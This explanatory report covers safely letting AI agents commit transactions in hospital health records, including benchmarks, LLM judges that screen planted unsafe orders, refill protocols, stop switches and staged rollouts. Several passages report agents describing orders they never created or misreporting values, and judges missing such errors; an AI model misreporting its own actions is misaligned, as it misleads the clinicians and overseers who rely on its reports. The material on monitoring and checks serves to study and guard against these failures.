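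The study shows that this can happen, but not how often it would with a better agent. Both models were small and compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and they used the original MedAgentBench software, with its error-prone web requests. When an agent passed a task in all five runs, its orders had no clinical differences, and none of the 251 passing runs used an address that the server would reject. The study therefore shows weak agents failing in different ways. PhysicianBench provides some evidence about a stronger agent, since GPT-5.5 completed about a third of the tasks in some runs but not others, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare the orders.

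### Whether AI judges catch unsafe orders

Checking thousands of test runs by hand is slow, so developers often use a second model to judge them. A hospital might also want such a judge to screen live orders. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) measured how well such judges work by planting errors in correct MedAgentBench runs. Each of the 416 faulty runs had one error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, or a skipped laboratory check. Six open models judged the faulty runs and the correct originals separately.

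The result depended heavily on what the judges could see. For errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, the last column below shows how much more often the judges flagged a faulty run than its correct original, in percentage points.

| What the judge saw | Correct runs flagged by mistake | Extra flags on faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | 54% | −1 |
| Also the agent's calls | 39% | 46 |
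| Also the EHR's responses | 7% | 81 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 81 |

A judge that sees only the final answer cannot detect these errors, because the faulty and correct runs look the same. It needs the EHR's responses to compare the agent's actions with the patient's actual results. Also giving judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made them worse at detecting when the agent had misreported a value. In some of these cases, the judge wrote that the value contradicted the record but still rated the run safe.

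Although its developer had adapted it for medicine, MedGemma 27B missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges caught all nine.

False alarms make up a larger share of warnings when errors are rare. Suppose 10 orders in 1,000 are wrong. The strongest judge would catch eight or nine of them but also flag about 26 correct orders, so a quarter of its warnings would be right. If 50 orders in 1,000 were wrong, 63% of its warnings would be right. Staff who mostly see false alarms may start to dismiss warnings, as clinicians do with drug alerts.

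Fixed rules and AI judges made different mistakes. A rule-based checker with access to the full record caught every skipped laboratory check, which MedAgentBench's own grader always missed. But the checker missed every wrong code and most wrong units, all of which a majority vote of the judges caught. The checker found 71% of the planted errors, the majority vote found 87%, and together they found 97%.

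That figure probably overstates how well the combination works. Ghafouri used only correct runs that the checker had already passed, so the study can't show how often the checker would flag good orders. The errors were also artificial, with one per run, and no clinician reviewed how serious they were. A hospital can use rules and a judge together to sort test runs for human review, but this study doesn't support letting a judge approve live orders in place of a person.

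### What to rerun before any live write

Public tests can help a hospital choose a model, but they can't show how the whole tool will behave with its own order catalogue, permissions and data. Before the tool writes to a live record, or even starts a silent trial on live cases, the hospital should test it in a copy of its own EHR:

1. **Use the exact setup that will go live.** This includes the model version, instructions, functions and access token. The second version of MedAgentBench shows how much the software around the model matters.
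2. **Collect separate cases for each type of action.** For an A1c order, 59 error-free cases are enough to show an error rate below 5%. A drug order needs a stricter limit and so more cases.
3. **Include cases where the agent should do nothing or ask.** Examples are a recent A1c, no A1c at all, a drug named only in free text and a vague request.
4. **Include patients who are easy to confuse.** Two people with the same name and similar birth dates are a good start. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research in which clinical agents acted without noticing errors in a patient's identity.
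5. **Run each case at least five times, with other requests on the server.** Compare the drug, dose, patient and destination, as well as the pass or fail result.
6. **Compare the record before and after every run.** This reveals extra entries and orders that the agent reported but never created.
7. **Make the server reject some orders.** The agent should report the failure or hand the task to a person.
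8. **Plant errors to test any automated checker.** Count the errors it misses and the correct orders it flags.

The hospital should set its error limits before it sees the test results, and a single order for the wrong patient should be enough to fail the tool. Averages can hide this kind of error, since an agent that books 299 appointments correctly and puts the 300th in the wrong patient's chart still has a success rate of 99.7%.

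The results apply only to the version the hospital tested. If the vendor changes the model or the hospital changes its order catalogue, the same cases must be rerun before the tool writes to records again. It is therefore worth storing the cases with their correct answers and automating the comparison.

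## Allowing a tool to commit approved transactions

A hospital can approve a tier 4 tool's transactions one at a time, or approve a type of transaction in advance through a standing rule.

### Approving each item or approving the type

Suppose a patient at the diabetes clinic asks to renew their metformin. With item-by-item approval, the tool prepares the renewal, the doctor approves it, and the tool saves the prescription and sends it to the pharmacy. With a standing rule, the hospital has already decided that the tool may renew metformin for any patient who meets certain conditions. The tool checks the conditions and sends the prescription, and the doctor hears about it afterwards.

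| | Approval of each item | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| What a person decides | Whether this patient gets this prescription | Which drugs and patients qualify |
| When | Before every transaction | When the hospital adopts or reviews the rule |
| Typical failure | The reviewer approves an error without noticing it | A flaw in the rule affects every patient it covers |
| Staff time saved | The steps after approval | The review as well |

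An approval should cover only the exact transaction the person saw. The software can store the approved patient, drug, dose and quantity, and block any transaction that differs. The approval should also expire, because a failed pharmacy link could delay the prescription and the chart may change in the meantime.

Item-by-item approval saves little time compared with tier 3, because someone still has to review every transaction. It helps most when approval sets off several routine steps, such as sending the prescription, telling the patient and closing the request. Standing rules save more time, but they remove the person who might have caught a mistake.

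### Standing orders for nurses and pharmacists

Clinics have long used such rules for staff. A standing order authorises a nurse or pharmacist to act for any patient who meets its conditions, and a refill protocol lists the conditions for renewing a drug.

*Leveraging and Improving Refill Protocols at Your Health System* (Tokazewski, Peifer and Howell, 2022) describes how Penn Medicine, which processes about 11 million refills a year, checks refill requests against protocols. A protocol may require a recent visit or blood test, or a result within a safe range, such as for potassium. A request passes only if it meets every condition. In the paper's analysis, 58% of requests passed, 24% failed and 18% were for drugs without a protocol. A nurse may approve a request that passes, with a cosignature from a prescriber. If a test is overdue, staff prepare the order for it, and if a result is abnormal,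 the request goes straight to the prescriber.

Writing the conditions takes work. Penn's committee amended about 89% of the protocols its EHR vendor supplied, and it reviews every protocol in use each year. It also found that one drug can need two rules. Psychiatrists check blood levels of carbamazepine when they prescribe it for bipolar disorder, but neurologists typically don't when they prescribe it for seizures. A tool that applies these rules therefore has to know which department a request comes from.

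People who work this way have a good safety record, though much of the evidence is indirect. Cochrane's *Prescribing roles for health professionals other than doctors* reviewed 46 studies with 37,337 participants, nearly all comparing nurses or pharmacists with doctors. Patients of the nurses and pharmacists did at least as well on blood pressure, diabetes control and cholesterol. Adverse events also differed little, but the reviewers had low certainty in that finding because many studies reported them poorly. These prescribers had a good deal of autonomy, and many could call on a doctor, so the results reflect trained judgement more than the use of rules.

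Direct counts of errors are scarcer. *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* found 10 errors in 4,258 orders (0.2%) at a London teaching hospital. Studies of refill programmes tend to measure speed and completeness instead. *Implementation of a Multidisciplinary Medication Refill Protocol* (Khan, Kram and colleagues, 2023) found that a nurse-run protocol made refills faster and more predictable in two Milwaukee clinics, but it did not measure safety. *Outcomes of a pharmacist-managed medication refill program* (Billups, Delate and colleagues, 2013) looked at drugs for which a blood test was due. Patients had completed the monitoring within a month for 49% of these drugs when pharmacists managed the requests, compared with 29% under usual care. Since about half the monitoring was still outstanding even with pharmacists, an automated tool will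 often receive requests for drugs with overdue tests.

People working under a standing order can also stop for reasons that nobody wrote down. The *Medication Refill Standing Order* (2011), a nine-page policy for nurses and pharmacists, lets them question any refill and refer it to the prescriber, and requires them to contact the patient if a drug is running out too fast. Software stops only for conditions someone has specified, so a hospital can't give it the nurses' protocol unchanged.

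Software also works on a larger scale. If a tool committed every Penn request that passed, it would renew about 6.4 million prescriptions a year. At the London pharmacists' error rate, about 13,000 of those renewals would be wrong. The two settings differ too much for this calculation to be a forecast, but it shows why a low error rate isn't enough without a way to find and reverse the errors.

### Which transactions to release first

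A good first transaction meets five criteria:

- The type is narrow, such as booking a routine diabetes follow-up.
- Ordinary code can check every condition, with no need for a language model's judgement.
- A mistake does little harm.
- Staff can undo it easily.
- Someone will notice a mistake soon.

The table ranks five common transactions by these criteria. The order is a judgement, and a hospital could reasonably swap the first two.

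| Rank | Transaction | What code can check | Likely harm if wrong | Undoing it | When someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reminder with fixed wording | Patient, time and phone number | A missed visit, or PHI sent to a stranger | A second message can correct the first | Often when the patient reads it |
| 2 | Booking one type of visit | Open request, visit type and free slot | A delay or a wasted slot | Cancel and rebook | Often when the patient gets the confirmation |
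| 3 | Referral intake | Contact and insurance details, but not urgency | A late diagnosis | Staff can correct the entry but not recover the time | Possibly weeks later |
| 4 | Repeat prescription | Most of the conditions | Serious for some drugs | Only until the patient takes the drug | Possibly when the patient falls ill |
| 5 | New order | Dose limits and allergies, but not whether the treatment is right | Up to severe | As for a repeat prescription | As for a repeat prescription |

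A reversible entry isn't always safe. Roberts and Kowalczyk include referral intake among the jobs whose actions are often reversible, and staff can change a referral from "routine" to "urgent" in seconds. But if the tool files a suspected cancer referral as routine, nobody may look at it for a month. The hospital could let the tool enter the contact details and have a nurse set the urgency.

The consultancy Healthcare IT Leaders gives similar advice in *Epic UGM 2026* (2026). It recommends "boring" first jobs, such as filling cancelled slots from a waitlist, and calls diagnosis, medication and triage poor places to learn how to manage agents. It also suggests that a person should at first review anything that reaches a patient or an insurer. Reminders could meet this condition if a person approves the fixed wording once, but each message that the model writes itself would need its own review.

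### Undoing the entry and undoing the effect

Cancelling an entry corrects the record. Whether it also protects the patient depends on how far the transaction has gone, as with a metformin prescription for the wrong dose:

| Where the prescription is | What staff can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in the EHR but not sent | Cancel it | Nothing outside the record |
| At the pharmacy | Send a cancellation or phone | The pharmacy may have filled it already |
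| With the patient | Phone the patient | Tablets at the wrong dose in the house |
| Taken | Treat any effects | The harm already done |

An "undo" button that works the same way at all four stages would mislead staff. At the later stages, the screen should show them whom to call.

The pharmacist may catch an error but is not a dependable last check. *The Practice Guidelines for Multidose Drug Dispensing Need Revision* examined prescriptions for patients who receive their medicines in pre-packed bags. Pharmacists often intervened when a prescription had a formal problem, but still dispensed 54% of these prescriptions while they were invalid. Many of the patients had only a few days' supply left, which may have made the pharmacists reluctant to refuse. Patients who ask for renewals are often running low too.

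### A repeat prescription, step by step

Suppose the patient now takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day and sends a portal message: "Nearly out of my diabetes tablets, can I get more?" A language model identifies the drug and passes a structured request to ordinary code, which carries out the remaining steps.

| Step | What the code does | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted drug list | Confirms that the rule covers metformin and that the clinic has prescribed it to this patient | Renewals of opioids or chemotherapy, and first prescriptions |
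| 2. Identity check | Matches the signed-in patient to one chart | A prescription for someone with the same name |
| 3. Recent laboratory value | Checks the date and the result of the last kidney test | A dose the patient's kidneys can no longer handle |
| 4. Interaction check | Compares metformin with current medicines and allergies | A conflict with a drug another doctor has just started |
| 5. Duplicate check | Looks for other active or pending metformin prescriptions | A double supply, or the old 500 mg tablets alongside the new ones |
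| 6. Commit | Saves one prescription under a unique request number | A second prescription if the software tries again |
| 7. Reading the record back | Fetches the saved entry and compares every field with the request | A missing entry, a changed dose or the wrong chart |
| 8. Notice to the clinician | Adds the renewal to the prescriber's list | A mistake the rule did not foresee |
| 9. Undo window | Holds the prescription for a set time before sending it | An error that someone spots in time |

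If any of the first five checks fails, the tool commits nothing and passes the request to a person. Missing data should count as a failure, because an empty laboratory field may mean that the patient had the test elsewhere or never had it.

A short drug list can cover a large share of requests. Penn raised the share of requests covered by a protocol from 49% to 82% by focusing on 30 commonly prescribed drugs or drug classes. The 2011 standing order excludes controlled drugs, oral steroids, chemotherapy, antibiotics, antidepressants and antipsychotics, and a tool's list should be at least as strict.

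The laboratory check needs a limit for the value as well as for the date. For metformin, the 2011 order requires an annual test of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, but gives no cut-off. If last week's creatinine was very high, code that checked only the date would still approve the refill, whereas a nurse who saw the result would stop.

The tool must also have access to the results. In Utah, Doctronic runs an AI service that renews prescriptions under a state waiver. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* note that public materials don't show that the service has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should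 make access to patients' existing records a condition of the pilot. A hospital's own tool starts with an advantage because the results are already in the hospital's EHR.

Penn's refill protocols leave drug interactions to a separate layer of the EHR, so a drug can pass the protocol and still be unsafe to combine with the patient's other drugs. Under the 2011 order, a nurse who sees an interaction alert may proceed if the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. This is a poor rule for software, since the patient may have started another drug last week. But EHRs produce so many alerts that sending every one to a person would defeat the purpose of automation. The software could send only the serious alerts and any that have appeared since the last renewal.

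Duplicate and mistaken refill requests are common. At University Hospitals in Cleveland, two pharmacists authorised over 14,000 refills in a year. Pharmacy Times' *Case Study* reports an estimate that about a third of requests were denied, mostly because they named the wrong prescriber, were duplicates or were for drugs that had been stopped. A tool that approves nearly every request in a similar clinic is probably approving some that should be denied.

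**Committing and reading back.** If the EHR doesn't reply, it may have saved the prescription even though the confirmation was lost, so the software should look for the unique request number before trying again. Reading the record back also catches the failure seen in PhysicianBench, where agents described orders they had never created. However, this check covers only the hospital's copy. *Tracking eScript Errors in a Community Pharmacy* (2022) found that pharmacists sometimes had to correct prescriptions because of defects in the transmitted data. A hospital could compare a sample of its prescriptions with what the pharmacy received.

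A separate notice for every renewal would add back the inbox messages the tool was meant to remove, so one daily list may work better. Each renewal has to be held long enough for someone to read that list and cancel any mistakes. A four-hour hold that starts at midnight gives no protection, because it ends before anyone is likely to read the list. Many patients ask a few days before their medication runs out and can wait until the next afternoon, but a request from anyone who has already run out should go to a person at once.

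Refusing a refill can also cause harm. If the patient's last kidney test was 14 months ago, step 3 fails, but stopping metformin may be worse than a short delay in testing. The 2011 order allows a refill to give the patient time for the overdue test. The tool could pend orders for both the test and a short supply of metformin, and a clinician would decide.

### Caps, stop switches and partial failure

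A standing rule can go wrong for many patients before anyone notices. The number affected is roughly:

patients affected = transactions per hour × hours until someone stops the tool

If a tool commits 60 renewals an hour and a fault begins at 6 p.m. on Friday, the fault will affect 3,720 patients by 8 a.m. on Monday. A cap of 40 a day would limit the number to 160. For comparison, the Cleveland pharmacists authorised about 40 endocrinology refills a day. A starting cap can match the number of transactions that staff could review and reverse in a day, and the hospital can raise it as evidence accumulates.

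Besides a cap on total transactions, the hospital needs a cap for each drug and one for each patient, so that a tool stuck in a loop can't send the same person ten prescriptions. The gateway between the tool and the EHR has to apply these caps to all agents' combined transactions.

**The stop switch** should cut off write access at the gateway, not just tell the model to stop. Blocking new access tokens isn't enough, because an existing token may work for up to an hour, long enough for another 60 prescription renewals. The switch also has to freeze prescriptions still in the undo window.

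Healthcare IT Leaders argues that a named operational role should control the off switch, so that a charge nurse can stop an outreach workflow at 2 a.m. without filing an IT ticket. Some stops can be automatic. For example, a single saved prescription that differs from its request is enough to justify halting the tool until someone has investigated. Staff should practise stopping the tool and taking over its waiting requests, because patients may otherwise run out of medicine while it is off.

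**Partial failure** means that some steps of a transaction succeed and others don't. The EHR might save the new 1,000 mg prescription but fail to end the old 500 mg one, leaving both active. If the hospital's server supports it, FHIR lets software group several changes so that the server accepts all of them or none. The group can't include steps outside the EHR, such as contacting a pharmacy or sending a text message, so the software should finish and check the EHR changes first.

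The tool needs written instructions for recovering when a later step fails. Suppose it books a slot but can't send the confirmation. The patient could lose the slot if the tool cancelled the booking, so it is better to keep the booking and ask a receptionist to phone. If the tool can't determine whether a step succeeded, it should record the result as unknown and stop.

**A named owner** decides when to pause the tool, who may change its rules and how many transactions to check by hand. Roberts and Kowalczyk point out that an agent acts faster than anyone can watch, so people have to supervise it through the log. The log therefore has to show, in order, which conditions the tool checked, what values it found and what it did next. Epic's Agent Factory makes a named owner more important because it lets operational teams configure agents without programming. A clinic manager could loosen a condition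 in minutes, so the hospital should require the owner's approval and a new test for every change.

### What is live and what is planned

Few public accounts from late 2026 describe an AI tool committing transactions in a hospital's live record. Some of the best-documented "agents" produce summaries. In July, HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) described agents built with Agent Factory. Advocate's pharmacy agent summarises the chart for pharmacists verifying orders, and ECU's two agents summarise records for transfer nurses and discharge planning. ECU says one of its agents saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations. All three are tier 1 uses if nobody saves the text.

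Other Advocate agents automate parts of infusion scheduling and patient messaging, which is closer to tier 4. Whether they reach it depends on who confirms the booking and who sends the message, which the HLTH report does not specify.

The Medical University of South Carolina is expanding Emily, a voice agent made by SoundHound AI, to its retail and specialty pharmacies (Pennic, 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*). The agent is integrated with Epic, but integration could mean reading a refill's status, passing a request to staff or committing a renewal. A hospital comparing itself with such a deployment should ask which entries the agent creates.

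Vendors' announcements often overstate what their products do. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) describes the product's agents as "autonomous", but they present completed drafts for a clinician to sign off, which is tier 2 or 3. The 10 million in the headline is the number of follow-up tasks that scribes identify each week, not the number the agents complete.

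Epic's *Newsweek Explores Agentic AI in Healthcare* claims that the company's agents can check in with patients after missed appointments and schedule laboratory work, but it gives no count of completed bookings. Epic's AI for self-scheduling was already available in 2025, according to *Health systems navigate Epic’s growing AI portfolio* in Becker's Hospital Review. Self-scheduling is tier 3 if the patient confirms the slot on the screen.

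Several products that would write more are still plans:

- Epic is exploring agents for routine visits, partly to reduce delays in getting an appointment, as Diaz (2026), in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, reported in October.
- Healthcare IT Leaders expects general release of Agent Factory in 2027.
- Epic intends to support autonomous billing codes, starting with emergency and radiology visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*.
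- Oracle describes agents that organise appointments and manage waitlists as planned.

Patients may soon use their own AI agents to schedule appointments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* that Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, says health systems will have to block these agents or build their own. A clinic that allows patients' agents will need identity checks and caps for them too, since one agent could hold five slots while it compares them.

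Utah's staged pilots, which are outside hospitals, are the clearest case of AI completing prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests it received from January to September 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have since signed on to the state's wider programme.

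### Who may prescribe and who answers for an error

Unlike booking an appointment, prescribing normally requires a professional licence. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws in the United States limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. Britain has extended it to nurses, pharmacists and some other professions. NIHR's *Nurses and pharmacists can prescribe as effectively as doctors* distinguishes independent prescribers, who may prescribe any drug within their competence, from supplementary prescribers, who work to a protocol or under a doctor's supervision. An AI tool under a standing rule resembles a supplementary prescriber, but supplementary prescribers are trained and accountable people.

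A standing order for nurses therefore doesn't automatically cover software. The 2011 order makes "the RN or Pharmacist" the prescriber's agent, and Tokazewski and colleagues note that even nurses' authority to approve refills varies by state. Unless a hospital has a waiver or clear legal advice, the cautious course is for a licensed prescriber to approve each renewal. The tool can still run the nine steps and send the prescription after that approval.

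Utah made its exception through a 12-month agreement between Doctronic and the state's AI office and licensing division, under a law that lets the AI office waive rules for a trial (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The service can renew only drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

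In April, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, which its head says members learned about from the news. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board. It argues that clinicians remain liable for their decisions while AI companies try to avoid equivalent responsibility.

A *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper compares responsibility for mistakes made by doctors and by Doctronic. When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can identify a clinician, a licence, a licensing board and a malpractice insurer. With Doctronic, responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. Those terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. The company carries malpractice insurance, and the state agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, though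 Nonalgorithmic notes that the terms may make those remedies hard to use.

When a hospital runs its own tool, the patient can more easily tell whom to contact about an error, but the hospital and its vendors may still dispute the cause. A wrong renewal could come from the model, the hospital's rule, an outdated medication list or the EHR's interface. The contract should specify who investigates, who preserves the logs, who tells the patient and who pays. The tool's named owner can coordinate this work, but naming an owner does not by itself make that person legally liable or relieve the signing prescriber of responsibility.

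## Gathering evidence before moving up a tier

Tests in a copy of the EHR cover only the cases someone thought to include. Caring for real patients also involves late results, unclear messages and requests nobody predicted. A hospital can test how a tool handles these in four stages, each giving the tool more influence over care.

### Four stages of testing

Suppose the diabetes clinic wants an AI tool to book routine follow-up visits under a standing rule.

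| Stage | What happens | What it shows for the first time | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The tool works through last year's requests in a copy of the EHR | Whether it picks the right patient, visit type and slot | How it copes with live data |
| Silent trial | The tool runs on today's requests, and software records its choices without acting on them | Whether it copes with missing, late and changing data | How staff and patients respond |
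| Small supervised group | A few staff approve or reject each booking | Whether staff catch errors and approved bookings reach the schedule | Most rare errors, or how less careful staff would review |
| Wider release with sampling | The tool books by itself, and staff check a sample | Rarer errors, and results with ordinary staff and patients | Errors outside the sample that nobody reports |

Testing a tool on past cases is inexpensive and safe to repeat, but a finished chart contains information added after the request. If the test doesn't hide those later entries, the tool may look better than it is. The action recorded in the chart may also have been wrong, so someone has to check it before using it to grade the tool.

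In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool runs on the record as it stands that day, so later entries can't affect its output. Staff must not see the tool's choices, or they may copy them. When the tool's choice differs from the staff's, a reviewer who doesn't know which is which should decide which was right. The hospital also needs a plan for when the output reveals a danger to a patient, such as an urgent request that staff have missed.

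Silent trials work less well for agents, because each step can depend on the one before. A slot that the tool books in a silent trial stays open, so the tool may offer it to the next patient. The hospital can either end each silent case at the first write or simulate the result. Neither option tests what happens after a real booking, such as a failed confirmation message.

UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, starts AI agents in a "shadow-like mode" and grants them autonomy only after they prove accurate. Richard Zane, its chief medical and innovation officer, described the rule in *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), an article from Becker's Hospital Review. The agents work in documentation, patient flow, billing and scheduling, and have no access to ordering. AI may prepare an order, but a clinician must accept it. Yale New Haven Health similarly lets administrative tools that exceed set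 benchmarks run on their own, with periodic audits. The article doesn't give the scores that tools must reach at either health system.

### Why good reading or drafting is not enough

A tool that summarises charts well has shown that it can find and report facts. To book a visit, it must also choose the right patient, fill in every field, act only once and recognise when to do nothing. Summarising charts doesn't test any of these abilities. Duke's Scout completed more than 80,000 read-only tasks, so its log contains no evidence of how well it would write to the record.

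People also correct the work of lower-tier tools before it affects anyone. A doctor who reads "metformin 5,000 mg" in a draft will probably change it, and the final note will look fine. Good final notes may therefore reflect the doctors' corrections rather than the tool's accuracy. Records from tier 2 are still useful if the hospital keeps the original drafts, because the drafts show which facts the tool gets wrong.

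The gap can be large even within one test, as it was for the top-scoring model in the original MedAgentBench results.

### How many cases are enough

If a tool makes an error in a share *p* of cases, its chance of handling *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

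| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

A clinic that books 200 follow-ups a week would need 15 weeks to collect 3,000 cases.

The same arithmetic gives a lower bound on a tool's true success rate when each case is a pass or a fail. If a tool passes five cases out of five, the lower bound is only about 55%, because a tool with that success rate would pass five in a row about once in 20 attempts (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). If it passes 30 out of 30, the lower bound is about 90%.

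One error raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/*n*. To show an error rate below 1%, a hospital therefore needs about 300 cases with no errors or 475 with one. It should choose the number of cases in advance, because the bounds don't hold if it keeps testing until the results look good.

Strict tests also reject some good tools. A tool that makes one error per 1,000 cases has about a 26% chance of failing a 299-case test that allows no errors. The hospital can reduce this problem by using a larger test that allows one or two errors, at least when the errors are minor.

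### What a clean record can hide

**Rare harms.** An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500. If the tool then handles 100,000 cases a year, it will make about 100 such errors. For very rare harms, reviewing enough cases to measure the error rate is impractical, and the hospital has to rely on software limits, such as a maximum dose.

**Unrepresentative cases.** Suppose a renewal tool handles 500 requests without an error, but only ten come from patients with reduced kidney function. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.6% for all patients but about 26% for those with reduced kidney function. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for ten cases.) The hospital can include extra high-risk cases in the test, as long as it reports their results separately.

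Early cases may also be easier than later ones. The first staff to join are often enthusiasts who check carefully, and the first patients may have simple requests. Cases aren't always independent either. If the tool misreads one clinic's template, 50 cases from that clinic may contain the same error.

The 3/*n* bound assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find only a share *c*, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *c*). If reviewers catch 40% of errors, 500 cases with no detected errors support an error rate below 1.5%, not 0.6%. The hospital can estimate *c* by planting errors among the cases.

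### Scout's rollout at Duke

Yeh and colleagues describe how Duke moved Scout, its chart-search tool, from a trial to general use.

| Stage | Dates | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | September to December 2025 | Trial participants in seven specialties |
| Limited launch, first phase | September 22 to December 31, 2025 | 213 people who had worked with Duke's innovation institute |
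| Security and governance review | January to April 2026 | The limited-launch group, which kept growing |
| Limited launch, second phase | January to July 8, 2026 | More specialty groups, then others by word of mouth |
| System-wide access | From July 9, 2026 | 8,306 eligible accounts, after a course of about 11 minutes |

The stages overlapped. The limited launch began during the trial, and the security review took place while people were already using Scout. Duke's team also defined the stages in the table afterwards, so they weren't requirements Scout had to meet. This kind of rollout is easier to accept for a read-only tool whose early users had given research consent than it would be for a tool with write access.

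Duke found two defects after the trial had ended. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, first in that task and later in the instructions for all of Scout. No affected text had entered a patient's chart.

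The second defect, which Duke found in May, was in the software around the model. Scout uses a helper program to search the record, and this program could fail after it had started returning evidence. Because Scout checked for evidence only once, before it wrote the answer, it could in principle have given an unsupported answer. Duke moved the check to just before the answer and added two automated tests that run before every new release.

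The trial was too small to find faults like these reliably. Its 20 participants used Scout for about 100 chart reviews, and a fault that affects one review in 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in that many. Clinicians found the dose problem by examining one task closely, which suggests that specialist review can find errors that a larger number of general cases would miss. In a tool that prepares orders, the same mistake could have put a wrong dose in front of a prescriber.

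After the system-wide launch, the number of new Scout users rose from about three a day to 61. By then, Duke had replaced informal error reports with a form inside Scout, because the old channels couldn't sort problems fast enough. Yeh and colleagues had only 29 days of data after the launch and no complete record of incidents, so the study can't show whether the wider release was safe.

### Duke's thresholds for shared tasks

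Scout users can save an instruction, such as one for a discharge summary, and share it with colleagues. Duke asks for more evidence as more people use the instruction.

| Users | Evidence required | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| One | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the user checks every output | The user |
| About 1 to 5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patient cases | A local team |
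| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 runs evaluated on the same measures and safety, plus teaching material | A local team, with central review |
| Everyone eligible for that use | Continuing automated fact-checks, consistency checks and audits by an AI judge | Duke's governance process |

By August 2026, users had saved 752 tasks and run them 15,322 times. Two of these tasks had completed approval for use across the health system. Yeh and colleagues call the thresholds pragmatic and say nobody has independently validated them.

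If each case is a pass or a fail, a tool must pass all five to exceed 85%, since four out of five is 80%. By the earlier calculation, five passes support only the claim that the true success rate is at least about 55%. Duke scores cases with a rubric, which can give more information than pass or fail, but five patients still cover very few kinds of case. That may be enough for a summary that five colleagues will check, though it would be far too little for a tool that places orders. Even 30 passes out of 30 would be consistent with an error rate of about one in ten.

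The last stage relies partly on AI to check AI. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used language models to grade medical AI. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. None tested whether the grades stayed stable over time. Li and colleagues also warn that a judge from the same model family as the tool may share its blind spots and agree with its mistakes. At Duke, people review what the AI judge flags before anyone reports it as fact. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the judge missed, so a hospital should also have people check a random sample of the outputs the judge passed.

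### ChatEHR's rollout at Stanford

Stanford's ChatEHR began with 15 users in January 2025 and had over 150 by the end of its pilot. On September 9, 2025, Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and similar clinicians. Shah and colleagues report that 1,075 people had trained and become routine users, with 23,000 sessions in the first three months. The number of people with access rose almost 50-fold, while the number using it rose about sevenfold.

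During the pilot, Stanford surveyed users twice, interviewed 15 clinicians and administrative staff, and added features in response, such as a choice of time range and data sources. Before the wider release, it also measured errors in summaries, because it expected summaries to be a common request. The error rate was about the same after release, which suggests that the new users didn't get much worse results than the volunteers. Neither error measurement could show whether patients were safer.

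Shah and colleagues found that standard benchmarks weren't enough to monitor the chat window, since nobody can predict everything users will ask. The team could test Stanford's automations more directly because each performs one fixed task. For each one, they built a set of real patient records with answers that clinicians had checked. A tier 4 transaction also has a fixed task, so a hospital can test it the same way.

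### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's pilots come closer to a staged move into tier 4, although they run outside hospitals' EHRs. State waivers let two companies' AI services issue prescriptions with less physician review as they handle more patients.

| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | New prescriptions for acne | Renewals from a list of about 190 drugs |
| Physician approves each one before it is sent | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
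| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | A weekly sample | 5% to 10% a month |

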